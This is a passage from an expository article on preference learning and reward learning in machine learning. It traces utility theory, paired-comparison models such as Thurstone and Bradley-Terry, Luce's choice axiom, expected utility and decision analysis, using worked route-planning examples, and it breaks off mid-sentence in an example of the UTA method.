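# Preference learning and reward learning: what the field studies and why reinforcement learning uses its own name for it

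## What preference learning and reward learning mean

Preference learning is the study of how machines can learn what people prefer. Engineers use it to build search engines that reorder results according to which links people click, and to train chatbots on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Researchers in this branch often call preference learning "reward learning". They express what the machine learns about people's wishes as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step the program takes, and use those numbers to train the program.

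In much current work, that is the only difference. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), for example, has "reward learning" in its title and describes fitting a reward model, a trained network that serves as the reward function, as a widely used approach to "preference learning". The two names can still differ in meaning because their vocabularies have separate origins. "Preference" and "utility" come from philosophy, economics and decision theory. Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "reward" came from the study of animal behaviour and conditioning.

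### Preferences and utilities

A preference compares one thing with another from the point of view of a person or group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) therefore distinguishes it from the judgement that a single thing is good, and from the claim that one thing is better than another no matter who is judging.

A preference relation records how a person compares the options in a set. A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B for that person. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the person strictly prefers A. If both hold, the person is indifferent between them. Most theories also require the relation to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A or both hold, so that the person can always compare them. It is transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C.

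Real people's preferences can be incomplete or intransitive. Someone asked whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda is worse may have no answer, which makes their preferences incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a failure of transitivity with 1,000 cups of coffee. The first has no sugar, and each of the others has one grain more than the cup before. A drinker who cannot taste a difference of one grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, yet may clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

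Suppose a shopkeeper has a robot that can carry parcels from a depot to a customer's house by the canal path, the high street or the ring road. The shopkeeper prefers the canal path to the high street, the high street to the ring road, and the canal path to the ring road. Together, these preferences form a complete and transitive preference relation on the three routes.

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. If only the order of the numbers matters, the utility is ordinal. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent the shopkeeper's ranking, and 100, 2 and 1 represent it equally well. An ordinal utility adds no information to the ranking, but it is convenient because a computer can search for the largest number under constraints such as battery life. A utility function can represent a preference relation only if the relation is complete and transitive.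 If the shopkeeper preferred the ring road to the canal path but kept the other two preferences, the canal path would need a number higher than its own.

With a cardinal utility, the sizes of the gaps matter too, and gambles are one way to measure them. Suppose the shopkeeper is indifferent between the high street for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the canal path and a one-third chance of the ring road. If a gamble is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, which the von Neumann-Morgenstern utility theorem derives from conditions on preferences, then the high street lies two thirds of the way up from the ring road to the canal path. Utilities of 6 for the canal path, 4 for the high street and 0 for the ring road fit, and so do −6, −8 and −12, because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. These numbers can settle choices under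 risk that the ranking alone cannot, such as whether to try a canal path that is sometimes flooded.

A list of utilities for three routes can't score a fourth. To do that, the utility function has to take a description of the route as input, such as its length and how crowded it is, and an algorithm has to learn from the ranked routes how those features affect utility. The problem is one of learning because it requires generalizing from known comparisons to new routes.

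### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning divides a route into steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard account. At each step the agent, here the robot, is in a state, such as a particular street corner, and takes an action, such as turning left. The action leads to a new state, which may depend partly on chance, and earns a reward, a single number R(s, a) that depends on the state s and the action a. A reward that depends only on the latest step, not on earlier ones, is a Markov reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and any continuous piece of it is a segment.

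The return of a trajectory τ is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted:

R(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, all steps count equally, and the smaller γ is, the less later steps count. The goal of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the environment and the policy.

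In the robot example, each city block can count as one step. A quiet block earns a reward of −1, a crowded block −3, and a block where the robot must cross heavy traffic −5. With no discounting, the summed rewards reproduce the shopkeeper's ranking and also happen to fit the gamble.

| Route | Blocks, in order | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal path | six quiet | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | −6 |
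| High street | two crowded, two quiet | −3, −3, −1, −1 | −8 |
| Ring road | two quiet, two with crossings | −1, −1, −5, −5 | −12 |

Under the formal definition in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a reward function "generates" a person's preferences over segments if, whenever two segments differ in total reward, the person prefers the one with the higher total.

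A back lane that nobody has ranked, with four quiet blocks and one crowded one, has a return of −7, which puts it between the canal path and the high street. This prediction may be wrong, since the shopkeeper may dislike the lane for a reason unrelated to crowds or traffic. A utility function that takes descriptions of whole routes could have made the same prediction, but the reward function also gives a number for every part of a journey. If the robot finds the canal path closed after three blocks, its software can add up the rewards along each way onward, whereas the ranking doesn't cover half a canal path followed by a detour. A learning algorithm can use the same numbers to train a policy for every corner in the town, including those on none of the ranked routes.

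Dividing a utility into steps also requires assumptions that a ranking of whole routes does not. With a discount factor of one half, the high street's return becomes −4.875 and the ring road's −3.375. This puts the ring road ahead, contrary to the shopkeeper's preference, because its dangerous crossings come late and are heavily discounted. Subtracting 2 from the utility of every route does not change the ranking, but subtracting 2 from the reward for every step gives −18 for the canal path, −16 for the high street and −20 for the ring road, so the shorter high street overtakes the canal path. Christiano and colleagues avoid both problems when they fit a reward to people's judgements. They compare segments with equal numbers of steps, so a constant cancels out, and they leave out discounting, which assumes that people do not care when something happens within a short clip.

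### Two definitions

Machine learning researchers outside reinforcement learning would recognise the definition in *Preference Learning*, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier's (2010) entry in the *Encyclopedia of Machine Learning*. It defines preference learning as learning to predict an order relation on a collection of objects, given examples for which part of the order is known. The learner can model the relation between pairs of objects directly, or it can infer a utility function and sort the objects by their scores.

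In their introduction to a book of the same name and year, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier explain the drawbacks of each choice. Comparisons such as "this page over that one" can train a model of pairs directly, but the model may be intransitive, in which case it does not fix a unique ranking. A utility function always yields a ranking, but the comparisons only constrain its scores, which nobody has observed. Researchers can judge either kind of model by how well it orders things, for example by counting the pairs it puts in the wrong order. The revised entry in the 2017 *Encyclopedia of Machine Learning and Data Mining* allows for preferences that depend on context and for preferences that people reveal without stating them, but the task is still prediction.

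In a 2020 overview of research areas, Andrew Critch, who researches the risks of AI, describes preference learning as finding out what people prefer "in a form usable for guiding the policies of artificial agents". He explains that the common name for this in reinforcement learning is "reward learning", since researchers there write what they have learned about people's preferences as a reward function and then train the system on it. He attributes the recent interest in reward learning mainly to the growth of reinforcement learning. If another way of training agents displaced reinforcement learning, he expects that preference learning for that method would soon follow.

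Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier's learner succeeds if it predicts the order correctly. Critch's definition is stricter because it requires the result to be fit to guide behaviour. Suppose the robot's engineers fit a reward function to the shopkeeper's ranking, and by accident it gives 0 to any step across a flower bed. None of the three routes crosses one, so the function still predicts all three comparisons correctly and its ranking error is zero. A robot trained on it would go through the flower beds, because 0 is more than −1. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the same mismatch in general terms. The learner fits the reward function to comparisons of trajectories, but the agent then trains on it, so the resulting policy may be worse than it could have been.

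According to Kaufmann and colleagues, most work on reinforcement learning from human feedback assumes that the person has a utility function over trajectories and that this function can serve as the reward function, so that standard reinforcement learning methods apply. This assumption connects the two definitions. Researchers usually relate comparisons to numerical scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability of preferring one option to the other. Researchers who accept the assumption can learn a preference model and a reward function in a single step, and have little reason to keep the names separate. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) is a typical example. Its learner infers an unknown reward function from a person's choices between pairs of segments and the person's reasons for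 those choices.

Comparisons are only one source of evidence for a reward. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) uses "reward learning" for any technique by which an AI system learns a reward function from observing or interacting with people, and it lists natural language, numerical scores and corrections alongside comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning, the oldest variety, infers a reward function from observed behaviour, without comparisons. The word "preference" is also used for this kind of learning. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) use a person's "preferences" to mean the reward function behind that person's actions.

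Their results show that whether preferences can be learned can depend on what counts as learning them. They study a predictor that watches someone who is still finding out what is good, such as a film viewer trying one genre after another. They assume that the viewer's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero over time. In the simplest setting, where the choices are the same each time, the predictor can do well by guessing that the viewer's last choice is the best one. Its total shortfall then exceeds the limit on the viewer's own by at most 1. But for any method of estimating the full reward function, there is a viewer of this kind for whom the error never shrinks to zero. Knowing the best choice may be enough to recommend a film, but it is not enough to choose between the second and third best when the favourite is unavailable.

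### Two meanings of "value"

The word "value" also causes confusion. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy. When the robot is two blocks along the ring road, it has just earned a reward of −1, but the value of its state is −10 if its policy is to stay on that road, because both crossings lie ahead. In discussions of whether AI systems act as people want, a value is usually a moral or ethical principle, such as respect for the privacy of people who live beside the canal. Lambert notes that papers on learning from human feedback use both senses and do not always distinguish them. Preference learning has a third sense, in which a "value function" scores a single option with no future rewards involved. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier called this a latent "utility function" in 2010 and a latent "value function"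 in their 2017 entry. In the sections that follow, "value function" has its reinforcement learning sense, and moral values are called "moral values" or "principles".

From the psychology of the 1920s to the language models of 2026, the field has changed largely in what data it uses, what the learner produces, and what people use the result for. The data may be stated comparisons, answers about gambles, clicks, or behaviour that nobody intended as a message. The learner may produce an ordering, a utility function, a reward function, or a policy learned without first learning a reward function. People may use the result to predict a choice, to advise the person who made it, or to train a machine that acts.

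## 1927 to 1959: turning comparisons into numbers

The shopkeeper's ranking of three routes does not show how much better the canal path is than the high street. Between 1927 and 1959, researchers developed two ways to measure such differences. Psychologists and statisticians studied how consistently people judge one option better than another. If nearly everyone puts A above B, but people split almost evenly between B and C, then A and B are probably further apart than B and C. Economists and mathematicians studied choices between gambles. Both methods give each option a number, but they use different evidence and their numbers need not agree.

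### Thurstone's scale of crimes

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone measured how serious students at the University of Chicago thought various crimes were. He paired each of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, with every other, making 171 pairs. In each pair, 266 students underlined the more serious offence, guessing if the two seemed equal. Forgery was judged more serious than bootlegging by 75.4 per cent of them. The students were judging seriousness rather than what they would like to have, but the same method works for preferences. Thurstone pointed out that his scale would measure opinion, and that the students' opinion might be wrong by some objective standard.

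To turn percentages into distances, he supposed that a person's impression of an offence fluctuates. Forgery seems a little worse than usual on one occasion and a little milder on another. Over many occasions the impressions follow a normal, or bell-shaped, distribution, and its average is the offence's position on the scale. When a student compares seduction with forgery, both impressions fluctuate, so the difference between them does too. That difference also follows a normal distribution. Its average is the distance between the two positions and, if the impressions fluctuate independently, its variance is the sum of their variances. The student underlines seduction whenever the difference is above zero, so

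P(seduction judged worse) = Φ( (S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) )

Here S₁ and S₂ are the positions of seduction and forgery, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two impressions, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Thurstone used the formula in reverse to get distances from percentages. An even split means a distance of zero. In units of the standard deviation of the difference, 55 per cent gives a distance of 0.13 and 90 per cent gives 1.28, about ten times as far. He treated this unit as the same for every pair, combined the figures for each offence across all its comparisons, and put vagrancy, which the students judged mildest, at zero.

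Thurstone then estimated how much the impressions of each offence varied and checked the scale against the students' answers. Seduction had a position of 2.273 and a standard deviation of 0.438, and forgery had 1.562 and 0.613. The distance between them, 0.711, divided by √(0.438² + 0.613²) = 0.753, is 0.94, which predicts that 83 per cent of students would judge seduction worse. The actual figure was 82 per cent. For some other pairs the prediction was off by 6 or 7 percentage points, and occasionally by 8 or 9. He had calculated the positions from the same percentages, so this was a test of internal consistency, not a forecast. The scale could still have failed it, because 19 positions and 19 standard deviations cannot fit every possible set of 171 percentages.

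The scale ranked rape above homicide as the most serious crime, although 56 per cent of the students judged homicide worse when they compared the two directly. Rape ranked higher because students chose it as the worse crime more often in comparisons with the other offences. Thurstone thought chance might explain the discrepancy, and he may have been right. If opinion were evenly divided, a sample of 266 would produce a split this uneven about one time in twenty. Whether or not chance was the cause, an option's position on a scale depends on all of its comparisons, so it can contradict the majority's judgment of a single pair.

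Thurstone also acknowledged a weak point in his argument. The theory describes one person whose impressions fluctuate, but each student judged each pair only once, so the percentages reflect differences between people. Thurstone wrote in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, a companion paper on the general theory, that one can safely treat a group like a single fluctuating judge if it "is not split in some curious way with prejudices". If half the students had thought bootlegging a grave crime and half had thought it no crime at all, the scale would have placed it in the middle, even though no student held that view.

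The companion paper sets out five versions of the formula, each with stronger assumptions than the one before. The most general allows the correlation between the two impressions to differ from pair to pair, so there are always more unknowns than observations. The simplest, Case V, assumes that impressions of all the options fluctuate independently and by the same amount, which leaves only the options' positions to estimate.

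### The Bradley-Terry model

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simpler formula. Bradley had become interested in comparisons through taste tests, in which people judge more easily if they have only two samples to try at a time. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with proposing the same model first, in 1929, to rate chess players. Each option has a positive worth w, and

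P(A over B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

An option with a worth of 3 therefore beats an option with a worth of 1 three times in four, or at odds of 3 to 1. If the score s(A) is the logarithm of the worth w(A), the log-odds of choosing A over B are s(A) − s(B).

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collect more than a dozen derivations of the model in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. One of the shortest, which they trace to a 1955 paper by I. J. Good, assumes that the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. We can define s(X) as the log-odds of X over any fixed reference option R. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the log-odds of A over B are the log-odds of A over R plus the log-odds of R over B. This is s(A) − s(B), which is the Bradley-Terry model.

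Suppose A beats B 75 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often. Each of these odds is 3 to 1. In the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply, so the odds of A beating C are 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. In Thurstone's Case V, 75 per cent corresponds to a distance of 0.6745. The distances add, so A and C are 1.349 apart, and A should beat C about 91 per cent of the time. An experimenter would need nearly three thousand comparisons of A with C to tell 90 from 91 per cent, even if the two figures of 75 per cent were known exactly. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar results in practice. They are also close in theory, since Thurstone's model becomes the Bradley-Terry model if its fluctuating impressions follow an extreme value distribution instead of a normal one.

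To fit the model, a statistician looks for the worths that make the observed choices most probable. Bradley demonstrates this with a taste test of four versions of a product, in which nobody compared versions 3 and 4 with each other.

| Version | Chosen over 1 | Chosen over 2 | Chosen over 3 | Chosen over 4 | Total | Fitted worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 28 | 15 | 23 | 66 | 0.108 |
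| 2 | 112 | – | 46 | 47 | 205 | 0.519 |
| 3 | 39 | 17 | – | no data | 56 | 0.229 |
| 4 | 34 | 11 | no data | – | 45 | 0.143 |

Each time a taster chose version 1 over version 2, the probability of that choice was w₁/(w₁ + w₂). If the choices are independent, multiplying the probabilities of all 372 gives the likelihood:

L = w₁⁶⁶ w₂²⁰⁵ w₃⁵⁶ w₄⁴⁵ / [ (w₁ + w₂)¹⁴⁰ (w₁ + w₃)⁵⁴ (w₁ + w₄)⁵⁷ (w₂ + w₃)⁶³ (w₂ + w₄)⁵⁸ ]

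The powers on the top line are each version's total wins, and those on the bottom line are the numbers of comparisons for each pair. Once the design of the test is fixed, the totals are therefore all that the model needs from the results. At the maximum of L, the slope with respect to each worth is zero, which for version 1 means

w₁ = 66 / [ 140/(w₁ + w₂) + 54/(w₁ + w₃) + 57/(w₁ + w₄) ]

The unknown worths appear on both sides of the equation, so the statistician starts with a guess and improves it in rounds. If every worth starts at 0.25, the right-hand side for version 1 is 66/502, or 0.131. Doing the same calculation for the other versions and rescaling the worths to add up to 1 gives version 1 a worth of 0.137. The first four decimal places usually stop changing after about ten rounds. Reward models for language models are trained by maximising the same kind of likelihood, with a neural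 network computing the scores.

Version 1 won more comparisons than either version 3 or version 4 but has the lowest worth. It took part in more than twice as many comparisons as either of them, and more than half of its comparisons were against version 2, the strongest. The fitted worths also predict that tasters would choose version 3 over version 4 about 62 per cent of the time, although the tasters never compared that pair. The model's predictions are close to the results for the pairs they did compare. It predicts 116 wins for version 2 over version 1, against 112 in the data, and a statistical test gives no reason to reject the model.

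Bradley found that the model usually fitted his data on food and consumer products. Where it failed, one of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked, and people may have judged by that characteristic whenever it was present. Pooling people's choices can also hide strong disagreement. In a small test, two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. One chose diet 1 only once in ten comparisons, while the other chose it seven times in ten and liked it best. When their choices were combined, diet 1 came last and there was no clear difference between the diets.

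The model also needs some inconsistency in the choices to estimate how far apart the versions are. If tasters had always chosen versions 2 and 3 over versions 1 and 4, the likelihood would have kept rising as the worths of versions 1 and 4 shrank towards zero, so no finite ratio of worths would have been large enough. A perfectly consistent judge's choices therefore give a ranking but not the size of the gaps.

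### Luce's choice axiom

People often choose from more than two options. In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom that extends the Bradley-Terry model to menus of any size. If T is a full menu and S is a shorter menu taken from it, the probability of choosing i from S is

P(i from S) = P(i from T) / (sum of P(k from T) over every k in S)

Removing options from the menu thus leaves the relative odds of the remaining ones unchanged. If a diner chooses fish 50 per cent of the time, lamb 30 per cent and pasta 20 per cent, on a day without pasta they should choose fish 50/80 of the time, or 62.5 per cent. Choice probabilities obey the axiom exactly when each option can be assigned a worth so that the probability of choosing it equals its worth divided by the total worth of the options on the menu. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

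The axiom fails when some options are close substitutes. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to travel by car or by red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The axiom requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay even, and the commuter has no reason to prefer either colour, so each of the three options gets a probability of one third. More plausibly, the commuter still drives half the time and takes each bus a quarter of the time. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this difficulty in 1960, using recordings of music as his example.

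The commuter is indifferent between the car and either bus, and between the two buses, so the Bradley-Terry model fits these paired comparisons perfectly with three equal worths. The mistake appears only when someone uses those worths to predict a choice among all three options. Luce limited the axiom to simple decisions. He expected people facing complex choices to sort the options into categories first, as a commuter might decide between car and bus before looking at colours, and he expected the categories to affect the result.

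### Utilities from gambles

Economists of the 1930s generally held that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already seen in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than this order. The mathematician John von Neumann rediscovered the idea, and he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern popularized it in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944).

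Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which give outcomes with known probabilities. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B gives A with probability p and B otherwise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the four axioms in modern form. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, which must now hold for lotteries as well as for single outcomes. The other two are new. For all lotteries A, B and C:

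- Independence: for any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, there is a probability p at which the person is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them and assigns each lottery the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Applied to whole trajectories, the theorem gives a utility for each trajectory, but getting a reward for each step requires a further axiom.

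The proof builds the numbers from the person's own choices. It assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its utility is the probability of the best outcome in that gamble. The high street therefore has a utility of 2/3 for the shopkeeper, who was indifferent between it and a two-thirds chance of the canal path with the ring road otherwise. Suppose the back lane has a utility of 5/6, and the robot will toss a coin to choose between the lane and the high street. Independence allows the shopkeeper to replace each route with its equally good gamble, so the coin toss is as good as a ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 5/6 = 3/4 chance of the canal path. Any lottery over the routes reduces in this way to a single probability of getting the best one, and the shopkeeper prefers the lottery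 with the higher probability.

Lotteries fix the size of differences because they let a person weigh one difference against another. In the gamble, for example, the shopkeeper weighs the step up from the ring road to the high street against the step up to the canal path. Only the zero and the unit stay arbitrary. If u represents the person's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and these are the only alternatives. Squaring the utilities 6, 4 and 0 gives 36, 16 and 0, which preserves the ranking but not the indifference between the gamble and the high street. The gamble would now be worth two thirds of 36, or 24, which is more than the high street's 16.

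This argument depends heavily on the independence axiom, yet von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated it. According to Fishburn and Wakker's *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed it implicitly by treating outcomes a person is indifferent between as a single object. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements in 1950. The economist Maurice Allais soon found choices that violate it. In a common version of his example, the first choice is between one million dollars for certain and a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second choice is between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first case and the chance of five million in the second.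 But the second pair is the first with an 89 per cent chance of one million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11 per cent chance of one million too.

Some critics of the independence axiom think it is reasonable for people who choose this way to care about certainty for its own sake, while its defenders think these people are making an error they should correct on reflection. Fishburn and Wakker conclude that the axiom has often failed to predict behaviour, but they note that without it, methods that use expected utility to advise people have no justification.

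### Inconsistency and risk

The Bradley-Terry model measures strength of preference by how inconsistently people choose, while von Neumann-Morgenstern utility measures it by the risks they will accept. If a person always chooses the same option from each pair, the Bradley-Terry model yields no finite estimates of the gaps between options, but that person can still have precise preferences between gambles.

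Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, worked out when the two measures agree. They define a utility function u by choice frequencies alone, so that a person chooses a over b at least as often as c over d exactly when u(a) − u(b) is at least as large as u(c) − u(d). For u to also give the expected utility of even-chance gambles, the person must choose a over b at least as often as c over d exactly when they choose an even gamble on a and d over an even gamble on b and c at least half the time. Both sides of this condition compare u(a) + u(d) with u(b) + u(c), the first using how consistently the person chooses between outcomes and the second using choices between gambles. Experiments can test whether real people satisfy the condition.

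Suppose the shopkeeper is asked on many mornings, and chooses the canal path over the high street 75 per cent of the time and the high street over the ring road 75 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model makes the two gaps in value equal, whereas the earlier gamble made the second gap twice the first. Now suppose the robot can either take the high street or try a canal path that is open 60 per cent of the time, and must take the ring road if the path is closed. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the gamble is worth taking at any chance above one half, so the robot would try the canal path. The shopkeeper wanted a chance of at least two thirds, and would send the robot down the high street.

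The same problem can arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fitting a reward function with the Bradley-Terry model relies on the statistical justification, but training a policy to maximize expected return requires the axiomatic one, because it averages over chance outcomes. If the fitted scores rank outcomes correctly but misjudge the size of the differences between them, the agent will choose correctly when outcomes are certain but may still take risks that the person would refuse.

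Choices between gambles also leave it unclear what strength of preference is. Someone who values an even chance of £100 at £40 may care more, pound for pound, about the first £40 than about the next £60, or may dislike risk. The theorem gives £40 half the utility of £100 in both cases. Fishburn and Wakker describe a long disagreement over whether these utilities measure strength of preference or a new quantity.

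Choice frequencies can't distinguish a small difference in utility from a large one when a person always makes the same choice. If someone always takes six cents over five cents and always takes a large sum over nothing, both frequencies are 100 per cent, and Davidson and Marschak's definition would make the two differences in utility equal. They call this absurd, and their theory excludes options that a person always chooses. They also found the frequencies hard to observe. In a pilot study, people offered the same pair of gambles again almost always repeated their first choice, apparently because they remembered it. In the main experiment, 17 students each made 319 choices and were never offered the same pair twice.

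### Choices and preferences

Both methods as described so far require somebody to ask questions. In a 1938 paper, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to start from ordinary purchases instead, without assuming anything about what goes on in a buyer's mind. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another was affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for the first basket. The theory requires the shopper to be consistent, which means never buying the second basket when the first is affordable.

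For example, suppose tea and coffee both cost £1 a cup, and a customer spends £10 on seven teas and three coffees when four teas and six coffees would have cost the same. If tea falls to 50p and the customer switches to four teas and six coffees, for £8, the choices are inconsistent, because the original basket would now cost only £6.50. If coffee falls to 50p instead, the same switch is consistent, because the new basket costs £7 and a customer with £7 to spend could not afford the original at £8.50.

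Amartya Sen, also an economist, objected in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that choice and preference are different things. One of his examples is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Two prisoners who each care only about their own sentence might still not confess, because they follow a code of never betraying a partner. An observer would wrongly infer that they care about each other's sentences. A person who cannot rank two options but has to take one will also appear to prefer the one they take, even though they have no preference.

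One reply is to count everything that moves a person to act, including codes and promises, as a preference. This restores the link between choice and preference, but then a preference no longer shows what would make the person better off. In 2008, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a narrower position, arguing that economics aims to explain choices and doesn't need claims about the mind or welfare. That is a good answer if the aim is prediction, but it helps less if a machine is going to act on the result. If the shopkeeper walks down the high street each day only to keep a promise to visit a friend there, a model of those walks may predict tomorrow's route perfectly, and a machine using it may still send the parcels the wrong way.

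Amos Tversky, a psychologist, questioned whether choices are consistent enough to reveal any utility function. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), he offered people pairs of gambles from a series of five. The first gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble added 1/24 to the chance of winning and took 25 cents off the prize, so the last gave an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The chance was shown as a shaded sector on a wheel, which made the odds of neighbouring gambles hard to tell apart. Most participants tended to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better odds when comparing the first and last, where the difference in odds was easy to see. Their majority choices formed a cycle. No utility function can represent a cycle, and neither Thurstone's Case V nor the Bradley-Terry model can produce one, because under both models the option with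 the higher score wins more than half the time.

Tversky had selected his eight participants from a group of 18 because they seemed likely, after a preliminary session, to behave this way. His experiment is therefore good evidence that such cycles can happen, but not that they are common. Another reply is that the cycles are irrational. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original option and less money, so a machine that serves this person arguably should not copy the cycle.

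Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that a cycle in majority choices need not mean that anyone's preferences were ever intransitive. Suppose a person's ranking of three options varies with mood. It is A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Each ranking is transitive, but over a year the person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. Regenwetter and his colleagues found that changing but transitive rankings could explain most of the data they examined, including much of what researchers had taken as evidence against transitivity.

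This defence keeps transitivity by giving up the single, stable set of scores. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the person's choices would give A, B and C equal worth and predict an even split for every pair, although the person has a definite ranking every morning. Three people who each held one of these rankings would produce the same data.

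## 1976 to 2010: decision analysts elicit utilities and machine learning names a field

Someone choosing a medical treatment may know how they feel about each possible outcome but be unable to combine those feelings with the probabilities. Decision analysts do this for them by asking questions to work out that person's utility function, then recommending the option with the highest expected utility. Machine learning researchers instead used preferences to predict how people would rank things they hadn't been asked about, such as the results of a new web search.

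### The standard gamble

The analysts' basic question, the standard gamble, applies the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. The analyst offers a patient a choice between outcome B for certain and a gamble that gives a better outcome A with some probability and a worse outcome C otherwise. The analyst then varies the probability until the patient is indifferent. If A has a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, a patient who is indifferent at a 70 per cent chance of A has a utility of 0.7 for B.

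Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, describe a typical medical version. The patient imagines having a condition that limits their activities, and a pill that will either cure it or kill them painlessly. The interviewer asks whether they would take the pill, varying the chance of a cure until the answer changes. Some interviewers lower the chance in small steps, while others alternate between high and low values or keep halving the range. The method affects the final number. People's answers are also least reliable near the point of indifference, which is what the interviewer is trying to find.

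Even a perfect interview takes too long when there are many outcomes. Chajewska and her colleagues studied prenatal testing, where an outcome combines the type of test, whether the fetus has Down's syndrome, whether the woman loses the pregnancy, whether she knows the fetus's condition, and whether she has a successful pregnancy later. These attributes have 108 combinations, and more than 70 of them can occur in practice. With five gambles for each, the interviewer would have to ask at least 350 questions.

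*Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), by the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, became the classic book on how to break such a utility function into parts. The simplest form is additive, with one term for each attribute:

u(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

The analyst then only needs to measure how utility changes with each attribute separately. Chajewska and her colleagues suggest that a sum of terms for small groups of attributes might describe the prenatal outcomes with 27 numbers.

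Additivity is a strong assumption. Suppose the shopkeeper cares whether a parcel arrives quickly and whether it arrives intact. One gamble gives an even chance of a quick, intact parcel or a slow, broken one. Another gives an even chance of a quick, broken parcel or a slow, intact one. Each gamble gives a 50 per cent chance of a quick parcel and a 50 per cent chance of an intact one, so any additive utility function gives them the same expected utility. A shopkeeper who prefers the second gamble because it rules out the worst delivery does not have an additive utility function. Some preferences are not additive even when no risk is involved. A diner who wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish has no fixed utility for red wine that an analyst could add to the utility of the main course.

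### Utilities from a ranking

*Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making* (Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos, 1982) describes UTA, a method that does not use gambles. The person ranks a few familiar options, and a computer looks for an additive utility function that reproduces the ranking. It does this with linear programming, which minimizes or maximizes a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums.

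Siskos (2018), in *UTA Methods & Applications*, works through an example in which a traveller ranks five ways to cross a city. Siskos assumes that utility never falls as the price drops, and that it follows one straight line as the price drops from 30 to 16 and another from 16 to 2. The unknowns for price are therefore p₁ and p₂, the gains in utility from these two drops. Time has three such gains, t₁ to t₃, as the journey shortens from 40 minutes to 30, 20 and 10, and comfort has three more. All eight gains are zero or more and add up to 1.

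Each step in the traveller's ranking then becomes a constraint. The second metro route costs 2 and takes 20 minutes, without a seat, so its utility is p₁ + p₂ + t₁ + t₂. The bus costs 6 and takes 40 minutes, also without a seat. Its price is 10/14 of the way from 16 to 2, so its utility is p₁ + 0.71p₂. The traveller prefers the metro route, which means

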